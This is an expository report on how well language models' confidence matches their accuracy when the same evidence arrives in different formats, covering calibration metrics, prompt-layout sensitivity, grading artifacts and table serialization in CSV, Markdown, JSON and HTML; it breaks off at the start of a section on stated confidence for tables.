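# Calibration of language models when the same evidence arrives in an unfamiliar format

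## What calibration means when only the format changes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or word fragment. People use these models to answer questions from evidence such as a sales table, a patient's record, or a page of search results. Some of the answers are wrong, so it helps to know the model's confidence in each one, a number that expresses how likely the answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

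The same evidence can reach a model in many forms. The weight of a parcel might appear as a sentence, as a row of comma-separated values (CSV, the plain-text form of a spreadsheet), as a line of code, or as a row from a country that writes a comma where English has a decimal point:

- Sentence: Parcel 17 weighs 2.375 kilograms.
- CSV row, under the header `parcel,weight_kg`: `17,2.375`
- Line of Python code: `weight_kg["parcel 17"] = 2.375`
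- Row with a decimal comma, under the header `parcel;weight_kg`: `17;2,375`

A format change moves a fact from one of these forms to another without changing its meaning. A model may answer less accurately in one form than in another, and its confidence may or may not fall to match. Some of the best-known early evidence for calibration came from a single layout. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that their largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the options were listed before the choice, and they qualified the result with the words "in this format". Whether confidence still matches accuracy in another format has to be tested, which takes some care in choosing what to measure.

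### Three kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes out, as a number ("85%") or in words ("fairly sure"). Papers usually call it verbalized confidence. Anyone who can send the model a question can get it.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the words or letters of its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D where the answer goes, rescale them to sum to 1, and use the largest. If A has a probability of 0.45 and the four letters together have 0.75, with the rest on other tokens, the confidence in A is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that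 long answers don't score low just because of their length. They also show that the result depends on the text before the answer. A new format changes that text, so it can change this confidence even when the answer stays the same.

Agreement confidence is the share of repeated answers to one question that match the most common answer. Terranova and colleagues ask each question ten times with some randomness in the output; if seven of the ten answers are B, the confidence is 0.7. Open-ended replies can word the same answer differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, have a second model reduce each reply to a short standard form before counting.

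Agreement among sampled answers can be misleading when they all come from one format. Ten answers to the CSV version of a question may agree because the model misreads the row the same way each time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports worse calibration when sampling repeatedly from one wording of a question than when sampling across paraphrases.

### Three scores, and why one is too few

Suppose a model answers four questions. It gives two answers with confidence 0.9, both right, and two with confidence 0.6, one right and one wrong.

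Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their primary measure, following earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

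ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. In the example, the model is right 100% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 50% of the time at confidence 0.6. Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.1 in both cases, so the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

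Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The four squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.36, which gives 0.135. Lower is better, as with ECE.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c of a right answer > c of a wrong answer) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

The example has three pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in two pairs, and the third is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. Guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

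If the model's four confidences are all replaced with 0.75, its overall accuracy, the four answers fall into one bin where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. The ECE drops to zero, which counts as an improvement on that metric. But the Brier score rises from 0.135 to 0.1875 and the AUROC falls to 0.5, because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue more generally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model that always reports its average accuracy has zero calibration error on any test with that average.

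Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) make the point with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They create 100,000 questions with ten answers each, draw a difficulty between 0 and 1 for each question, and let each answer be right with probability 1 minus that difficulty. They then score four artificial ways of assigning confidence.

| Simulated estimator | Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
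|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Question difficulty | The chance of a right answer to that question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Random | 1 or 0 by lot, weighted by difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Overall average | Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The estimator that is always right about whether its answers are correct has the same ECE as the one that always reports 0.5, but the Brier score and the AUROC distinguish them. The estimator in the difficulty row is more troubling because it ignores the answer and still does well on all three scores. A real model could come close to it by telling hard topics from easy ones. Such a model would look well calibrated when the evidence is in prose, but its confidence would not reflect errors that come from misreading a table.

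Real models show the same trap. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared kinds of confidence on 842 questions for small models of the Qwen2.5 family, which got about 28% of the questions right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement confidence, yet its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. To explain the reversal they split the Brier score into parts:

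Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared distance between confidence and accuracy within groups. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for every kind of confidence. The four-question example splits into 0.01 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.135. Agreement confidence had about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence bunched near the average success rate, which keeps ECE low but gives little information about any single answer.

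If a format pushes all of a model's confidences towards their average, ECE can improve while the confidences stop being useful for finding mistakes. An experiment on formats that reports only ECE can miss this, so evaluations such as *CALIBER* (2026) report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

### Confidence lag

Calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that confidence can be well calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly off on parts of it, and format is one way to divide a benchmark into parts. For example, a model might report 75% confidence on every question in a test that is half prose and half CSV. If it gets 80% of the prose questions and 70% of the CSV questions right, its ECE on the whole test is zero, even though it is under-confident by 5 points on prose and over-confident by 5 points on CSV.

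There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor calibration in rare formats. Nakkiran and colleagues ask why a model trained only to predict the next token should be calibrated at all. Suppose it is 70% confident on some class of questions and right on 60% of them. Shifting probability away from its favoured answers would lower its prediction error, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The argument applies to test questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. If a format hardly occurs there, the correction would barely lower the training error, so training may not have made it. The argument also covers only base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction. In the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant broke calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning before the answer.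 Most people use models that have had this further training, and the calibration of those models needs checking even in familiar formats.

To compare two formats one needs a measure of how far confidence keeps up with accuracy. Over-confidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when that difference is positive. Say a model reading prose has an accuracy of 80% and a mean confidence of 82%, and on the same questions in an unfamiliar format it has an accuracy of 70% and a mean confidence of 80%. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points and confidence by 2. Over-confidence has grown from 2 points to 10. The difference of 8 points is the confidence lag:

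lag = (C′ − C) − (A′ − A) = (C′ − A′) − (C − A)

C and A are mean confidence and accuracy in the familiar format, and C′ and A′ are the same quantities in the new one. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced the measure in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, where they compared English with 13 other languages and found it positive on average. As the right-hand side of the formula shows, the measure has the advantage of subtracting any over-confidence the model already had, so a model that is equally over-confident in both formats has a lag of zero.

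Because of the same subtraction, the lag doesn't show whether a model is over-confident in the new format. A model with 80% accuracy and 72% confidence in prose, and 70% for both in the new format, has a lag of 8 points, although its average confidence in the new format matches its accuracy. Researchers therefore need to report the level of over-confidence alongside the lag. They also need to report AUROC, since averages don't reflect how confidence ranks the answers. Averages can also hide calibration errors. In the four-question example, mean confidence and accuracy were both 0.75, so over-confidence was zero, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled, and the ECE was still 0.10.

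Some lag is to be expected whenever a format makes questions harder. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they were over-confident on hard questions and under-confident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability of being within a certain number of years. When the margin was a single year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. The simplest explanation they discuss is statistical. Difficulty directly affects accuracy, but confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less. If this is right, a lag of 8 points in CSV may not be specific to CSV. It might equal the lag from any change that lowers accuracy by 10 points, such as harder questions in plain prose.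 A researcher would also need that comparison to attribute the lag to the format itself. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on the answers, because the confidence is 10 points too high either way.

### Steady confidence can be a fault

Invariance and calibration are easy to confuse. Invariance requires a model's confidence to stay the same when the meaning stays the same, while calibration requires its confidence to match its accuracy.

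The case for invariance treats confidence as a degree of belief about the world, as Matta and colleagues do. A parcel's weight does not depend on the file that records it, so an ideally coherent believer should be equally sure of it in every format. A reader that extracts the same facts from CSV and from prose is equally accurate in both, so invariance and calibration do not conflict.

Invariance and calibration conflict when the model reads one format less accurately than the other. If accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and confidence stays at 82%, the model satisfies invariance, but its over-confidence grows from 2 points to 12. A drop in confidence to 72% would violate invariance but serve the user better, because over-confidence would stay at 2 points. Ideally, accuracy and confidence would both stay the same across formats, but if accuracy falls, confidence should fall with it.

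Confidence may also score high for invariance because it hardly changes for any reason. Matta and colleagues measured how much confidence changed between two paraphrases of the same fact, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stated confidence and a form of token-probability confidence sat near the extremes of the scale and looked almost perfectly steady, with a shift as small as 0.025, while agreement confidence shifted by 0.163. But on a separate set of factual questions, the two steadier kinds were much worse calibrated, with errors of 0.778 and 0.700 (on a root-mean-square version of ECE), compared with 0.251 for agreement confidence.

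Xia and colleagues use a narrower test, which they call robustness, that avoids part of the conflict. They change the prompt and compare confidence only across versions that led to equivalent answers. An unchanged answer is as right or wrong as before, so its confidence should not change either. But the test excludes questions whose answers change with the format, and only those questions can lower accuracy. A model can therefore have both perfect robustness and a large confidence lag.

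### Lossless changes and ambiguous ones

The format changes discussed so far keep all the information. Converting a simple table from CSV to JSON, a text format that labels each value with the name of its field, is lossless because a program can convert it back and recover the original. A competent reader therefore has the same grounds for doubt in both versions. Any loss of accuracy comes from the model, as does any lag in adjusting its confidence to match.

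Other format changes make the evidence ambiguous. The date 03/04/2025 means 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States. Suppose that 70% of similar documents put the day first and nothing else in the text settles the matter. The best answer is then 3 April, with 70% confidence. A model that stays at 95% because the sentence version gave the date as "3 April" is overconfident. Because the information has changed, any reader should be less confident, and a model should not be required to keep the same confidence across the two formats.

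Whether a string is ambiguous depends on its digits and its surroundings. The program in *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* reads 12/31/03 as month first, since there is no month 31. For 01/02/03, it looks for other dates in the document that show the convention, and if it finds none, it assumes that the day comes first. Similarly, `2,375` in the parcel row from the beginning could, on its own, mean a little over two kilograms or more than two thousand. The semicolon between the columns suggests a decimal comma, and a value like `2,5` would confirm it, because a thousands separator is never followed by only one digit.

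Measured calibration also depends on the grading rule. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of questions about dates, the grader accepts any valid reading of an ambiguous date. Ambiguity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and a model that lowers its confidence to 70% because of it will look under-confident. If the grader accepted only one reading, the same answers would look over-confident. Results on ambiguous formats are hard to interpret without knowing which rule applied.

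An experiment can include changes in format and changes in evidence, and check that confidence responds only to the evidence. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports such a test on 24 scenarios. When paraphrases preserved the information, the measured probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one repeat and 100% in the other. When the evidence changed, the probabilities moved in the expected direction. However, the order of the evidence also had an effect, though it should not matter.

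### Why the questions must be the same

A comparison between formats needs the same questions in both, so that difficulty cannot explain a difference. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested one model on two collections of mathematics problems, Math500 and the harder MinervaMath, without changing the format. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. If MinervaMath had also been presented as JSON, the format would have looked like the reason confidence fell so much less than accuracy.

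Du and colleagues apply the rule strictly, keeping items identical across languages wherever parallel versions exist. Local exams and natively written tests of sentiment or toxicity vary in difficulty between languages, so the researchers count them towards a model's overall score but exclude them from the comparison with English. The value of pairing also depends on how well the conversion preserves each item. A program can turn CSV into JSON without changing the content, but a translator may make a question easier or harder.

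Paired items also show which questions the model's confidence changed on. Suppose the model that fell from 80% to 70% accuracy, while its mean confidence fell from 82% to 80%, was tested on 100 questions and lost ten correct answers without gaining any. Its confidence may have dropped by 2 points on every question, in which case the drop doesn't distinguish the new errors from the other answers. Or it may have dropped by 20 points on the ten lost questions and not changed on the rest. The lag is 8 points in both cases, but in the second, a user who double-checks only the answers with reduced confidence would catch all ten new errors.

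## Prompt wording and layout

Evidence usually reaches a model inside a template, the fixed text around it: an instruction, labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:", and the punctuation and spacing between them. Two people will rarely write the same template for the same task. Since at least 2021, researchers have measured how much these differences affect accuracy, but few have also measured confidence.

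### How a prompt favours some answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with prompts that show a few solved examples before the question. One task was to label film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%, depending on the choice and order of examples. Accuracy also varied across the 15 prompt templates they wrote for the task.

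They traced these swings to three biases. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review in the prompt, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test with 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. Under one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability above 50% of being positive. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have brought accuracy to 94%, so its token probabilities still separated most positive reviews from negative ones. But they were misleading as a measure of confidence, because an answer of "Positive" at 60% was probably wrong under that prompt.

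To estimate the bias of a prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with the text "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided the model's probability for each label by its probability for "N/A":

score(label) = p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points and made accuracy on SST-2 vary less between templates.

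Zhao and colleagues call this "contextual calibration", but they explain in a footnote that they don't mean matching confidence to accuracy. They evaluated the method by accuracy, so their results don't show whether the corrected probabilities were calibrated in this report's sense.

### Separators, spaces and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of prompts while keeping the words the same. They varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of answer options. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and calculated the spread, the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was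 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

Layout could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a second layout about 14% of the time. *State of What Art?* reports that paraphrasing the instructions also changed both the scores and the rankings in a test of 20 models on 39 tasks.

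The effect is smaller in newer, larger models. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of layout change and averaged the spread over ten tasks. The average was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, two much larger models from the spring of 2025. On some individual tasks, the spread for the larger models still reached 8 to 10 points.

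Seleznyov and colleagues also compared remedies, including batch calibration, which resembles the "N/A" correction but estimates the bias from the model's average output over a batch of real questions. It reduced the spread in six of eight small models and raised accuracy in all eight. However, it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and it degraded more than the other methods when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

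For the two large models, the researchers asked each question in several layouts and took the most common answer. The spread fell in 19 of 20 cases. The share of layouts that give the same answer could also serve as a confidence estimate, but the researchers didn't test whether it matches accuracy.

Training on varied layouts helped less. It raised accuracy but reduced the spread in only one of the eight small models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) reports a similar result with larger changes to wording and structure. The researchers trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. With every training method, the gap between the best and worst template remained at 40–57% of performance. Two specialised methods mostly did no better than using one template in each training batch.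 Mixing templates in a batch pulled 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

### Five prompts for the same questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured confidence alongside accuracy. They tested 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks: SST-2, AG News (sorting news items into four topics), MNLI (judging how two sentences relate), and the multiple-choice tests ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Their main results come from ten models trained to follow instructions, and the confidence results from five of those. Each model answered the same 500 questions from a benchmark under five prompts:

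- a baseline wording;
- the instruction moved away from the text it applies to;
- three solved examples added;
- no explicit instruction;
- a different output format, which on the two multiple-choice tests meant reasoning step by step before answering.

Some of these go beyond a format change. Solved examples add information, and step-by-step reasoning changes how the model arrives at its answer.

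Moving the instruction is closer to a pure format change. On the short texts of SST-2 and AG News, it lowered accuracy for all five models, by 6.1 to 47.1 points compared with the average of three other prompts. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, where guessing would give about 25%. On the two multiple-choice tests, accuracy changed by only a few points in either direction.

Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that, with the instruction further away, the model may treat a single sentence as text to continue, but they didn't test this. Mistral-7B's score on SST-2 fell from 88.4% to 43.4%, which fits their suggestion. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so the model may often have written something other than a label.

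The researchers also calculated the spread over four of the prompts, leaving out the one with the different output format. It ranged from 0.8 points for SmolLM2-1.7B on MNLI to 91.6 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on SST-2. The correlation between model size and spread was weak on every benchmark, ranging from −0.24 to 0.47. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B, nearly twice the size, had a spread of 50.0.

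With only ten models, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the data cannot rule out a moderate relation. The data are also consistent with the smaller spreads of DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, two models far outside this size range. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which compares 50 open models, likewise attributes sensitivity to several factors.

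The DeepSeek-R1 figure probably reflects more than the model's ability. A spread of 91.6 points means accuracy under the worst prompt was at most 8.4%, far below guessing. The model was trained to reason before answering, but the test limited its replies to 32 tokens, so many may have been cut off before they reached a label.

### When the grader misses the answer

A clearer case of this problem arose on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options. The five main models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% under the four prompts that asked for a direct answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, measured accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, a relative drop of 72–88%. The cause was the grading program:

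1. The prompt asked the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.
2. A model might then write some reasoning that began with "Let's compare the options" and finish with "The correct answer is B."
3. The grader checked whether the reply, or its last non-empty line, began with the correct letter.
4. The reply began with L and the last line with T, so the grader marked a correct answer wrong.

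Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two fixes for extracting answers from the model's replies. The first searched the saved replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B" and otherwise looked for a single letter near the end. It recovered 93.8% of the accuracy. The second added "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model continue with one of the four letters, which recovered 102.0%. The reasoning prompt had therefore done little or no harm to accuracy.

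Grading errors of this kind can make a model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence under both prompts, but the grader recognises so few of its answers under the second prompt that measured accuracy is 15%. The model would appear to have a confidence lag of 65 points, even though its calibration is the same under both prompts.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. They tested seven models with 12 templates and graded the answers both by standard methods and by having a second language model judge whether each was right. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with the standard method and 0.5 with the judge. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, also warn that multiple-choice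 results can be unreliable, especially when a model writes free text before choosing an option.

The standard method in the Gemma-2 comparison took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, as Sclar and colleagues did for their main results, and ignored the written answer. Seleznyov and colleagues found this method more stable than requiring the written answer to match exactly, so which method is safer seems to depend on the templates and on how strict the alternative is. Token-probability confidence uses the same option probabilities, so if the most probable option differs from the answer the model writes, the confidence doesn't apply to the written answer.

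Better grading does not remove the effect of the prompt on individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, they were right under some templates and wrong under others, even though average accuracy hardly changed. Confidence would have to change on those questions too to be useful for finding mistakes.

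### Two definitions of token-probability confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a second measurement problem in how they calculated token-probability confidence. It can be defined as the raw probability of the chosen letter, or as that probability divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. The second definition is the one that turned 0.45 into 0.6 in the example from Terranova and colleagues.

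The two definitions of confidence can differ greatly when a reply is likely to begin with an ordinary word. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 0.09 as its first token and the other letters a combined 0.01, with the remaining 0.90 on words such as "The". Its confidence in B is 0.09 by the first definition and 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90 by the second. If it is right on 90% of such questions, the ECE is 0.81 by the first definition and zero by the second.

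Across the 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. Part of this came from using different rules to decide which letter the model had chosen. With the same rule for both, the difference was 0.114. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on SST-2 with the different output format, where the ECE was 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

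The difference also depended on the prompt, averaging 0.085 when the instruction was moved and 0.247 when the prompt included three examples. A researcher comparing the calibration of these two prompts might therefore reach different conclusions depending on the definition.

For the reasoning prompt, both definitions use the first token of the reply, which comes before any reasoning, so neither measures confidence in the final answer.

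### Confidence that cannot be read

Stated confidence has a problem of its own, because a program has to find the number in the model's reply. After each answer, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a probability between 0 and 1, in the same words every time. For Mistral-7B, the share of replies with a readable number depended heavily on the prompt used for the original question:

| Benchmark | Baseline wording | Instruction moved | Three examples | No instruction |
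|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| MNLI | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| AG News | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 20.6% | 100.0% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

The model almost always gave a number when the prompt had no instruction, but almost never did on SST-2 with the baseline wording. An application using that wording would have had almost no stated confidence to work with, even though the model gave a number 66% of the time on average over the whole table.

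The limit on reply length may be part of the reason. The researchers allowed only eight tokens, so a reply that began with a full sentence would be cut off before it reached the number.

Leaving out the unreadable replies can also distort measured calibration, since the remaining answers may not be typical. The researchers therefore calculated calibration for stated confidence only where at least 80% of the replies were readable.

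### Whether confidence follows accuracy

Where the models' stated confidence was readable, it was far too high on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the five benchmarks. The five main models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability confidence. All five were still heavily over-confident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

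Question difficulty probably causes most of this over-confidence. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token-probability confidence, and sometimes better. The pattern resembles the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found without changing the format.

Testing whether confidence follows accuracy requires the mean confidence and accuracy for each prompt. For example, when Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.3% to 48.8% after the instruction was moved, confidence would have had to fall by about 43 points to match. But the study's supplement combines the prompts when it compares confidence with accuracy. For each prompt, it reports only the difference between the two definitions of ECE and the share of readable replies from Mistral-7B, and neither shows whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

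In Xia and colleagues' study, stated confidence hardly changed when they reworded the prompt for the answer. It scored 0.986 on their robustness score, where higher means steadier, compared with 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. But the score leaves out questions whose answers changed. Neither they nor Karmakar and Chatterjee tested whether confidence falls when a new wording turns a right answer into a wrong one, although Karmakar and Chatterjee have released the outputs needed to check.

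## The same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV

A language model takes in text as one sequence, so a program must first write out a table's rows and columns as a string, a step researchers call serialization. Common formats are CSV, JSON, HTML (the markup of web pages) and Markdown (a lighter markup for documents). A program can convert a simple table between any two of them without losing information.

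### One table written four ways

Here are three parcels in CSV:

```
parcel,weight_kg,city
17,2.375,Lyon
18,0.945,Turin
19,4.125,Ghent
```

In Markdown:

```
| parcel | weight_kg | city |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.375 | Lyon |
| 18 | 0.945 | Turin |
| 19 | 4.125 | Ghent |
```

In JSON:

```
[{"parcel": 17, "weight_kg": 2.375, "city": "Lyon"},
 {"parcel": 18, "weight_kg": 0.945, "city": "Turin"},
 {"parcel": 19, "weight_kg": 4.125, "city": "Ghent"}]
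```

And in HTML:

```
<table>
<tr><th>parcel</th><th>weight_kg</th><th>city</th></tr>
<tr><td>17</td><td>2.375</td><td>Lyon</td></tr>
<tr><td>18</td><td>0.945</td><td>Turin</td></tr>
<tr><td>19</td><td>4.125</td><td>Ghent</td></tr>
</table>
```

Without line breaks, the table takes 62 characters in CSV, 107 in Markdown, 158 in JSON and 213 in HTML. Token counts rise in the same order. In *TQA-Bench* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about several linked tables, the smallest databases averaged 3,730 tokens in CSV, 5,400 in Markdown, 5,750 in JSON and 10,500 in HTML.

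The formats also differ in how far a value is from its column name. To interpret 4.125 in the CSV version, a model has to match the second value in the row to the second name in the header. In a long table, that header may be thousands of tokens away. JSON repeats the name right before each value, but this pushes the values in a column further apart. The weights 2.375 and 0.945 have 9 characters between them in CSV and 48 in JSON, which might make it harder to compare parcels.

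Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TABQAWORLD*, argue that separating neighbouring cells in this way causes errors in reading rows and columns. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model the same tables as text and as pictures. It answered 81.8% of questions correctly from pictures, 72.2% from JSON and 71.2% from Markdown, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. The higher accuracy from pictures fits their argument, but the difference between JSON and Markdown is within the margin of error.

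HTML can also mark a cell as spanning several rows or columns. CSV and standard Markdown have no way to express this, so converting a table with merged cells to either format can lose information.

### Accuracy in each format

In *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 simple tasks, such as finding the value in a given row and column or naming the column that contains a value. GPT-3 did better with JSON than with CSV, HTML or Markdown. The researchers suggest that repeating column names helps because it keeps the relevant information close together. HTML was so long that up to half as many rows fitted into the prompt.

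The best format depended on the task. HTML had the highest accuracy at naming the column that contains a value (79.8%, compared with 65.0% for JSON) but the lowest at finding the row (52.3%, compared with 78.9% for JSON). Replacing the column names with `col_0`, `col_1` and so on raised accuracy at naming the column by 25 points in JSON and lowered it by 36 points in HTML.

TQA-Bench (Qiu et al., first released in 2024) found nearly the reverse ranking when it tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Markdown was usually best and JSON usually worst. On simple lookups in the smallest databases, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% with Markdown and 65% with JSON. Markdown lost its lead over CSV in the largest databases, where the two formats scored within one point of each other for all three models.

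Part of the reversal may come from differences in JSON layout. Singha and colleagues labelled every row with its number, which should help a model find a given row. TQA-Bench may have used another layout, because its JSON needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as CSV, which is surprisingly few if every row repeated every column name.

Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, tested five much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They generated 1,089 tables, ranging from plain grids to tables with merged cells and several levels of headers, and asked four questions about each. Average accuracy across all these tables was within half a point for HTML, Markdown and CSV. On HiTab, a collection of real tables with complex headers, accuracy was much lower, and HTML led CSV by 2.9 points.

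| Format | GPT-3, simple tasks (Singha and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, smallest databases (Qiu and colleagues) | Five large models, generated tables (Kim and colleagues) | Five large models, HiTab (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 75.8% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 26.6% |
| Markdown | 67.3% | 46.6% | 81.0% | 28.5% |
| HTML | 71.4% | 44.0% | 81.2% | 29.5% |
| JSON | 77.9% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

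The near tie on generated tables may be partly due to Kim and colleagues keeping only questions that two small models had already answered correctly, which removed many hard cases. The gap on HiTab may also be partly due to grading, which required an exact match. When the grader compared only the numbers in the answers, HTML's lead over CSV shrank to 0.4 points.

An average across models can hide a problem with one of them. LaTeX, a typesetting language that the researchers also tested, came last on the generated tables at 77.7% but second on HiTab. They compared it question by question with LTEM, their own extension of Markdown, which scored 81.3%. Their counts imply that Qwen3-235B was about 15 points less accurate with LaTeX, while the other four models lost about one point or less. Qwen therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the average gap, so a company would need to test the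 model it uses.

None of these studies measured confidence.

### Stated confidence on tables

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) measured the confidence and accuracy of five models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables from WikiTableQuestions and 836 harder questions from TableBench, which includes numerical reasoning and data analysis. In the simplest set-up, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

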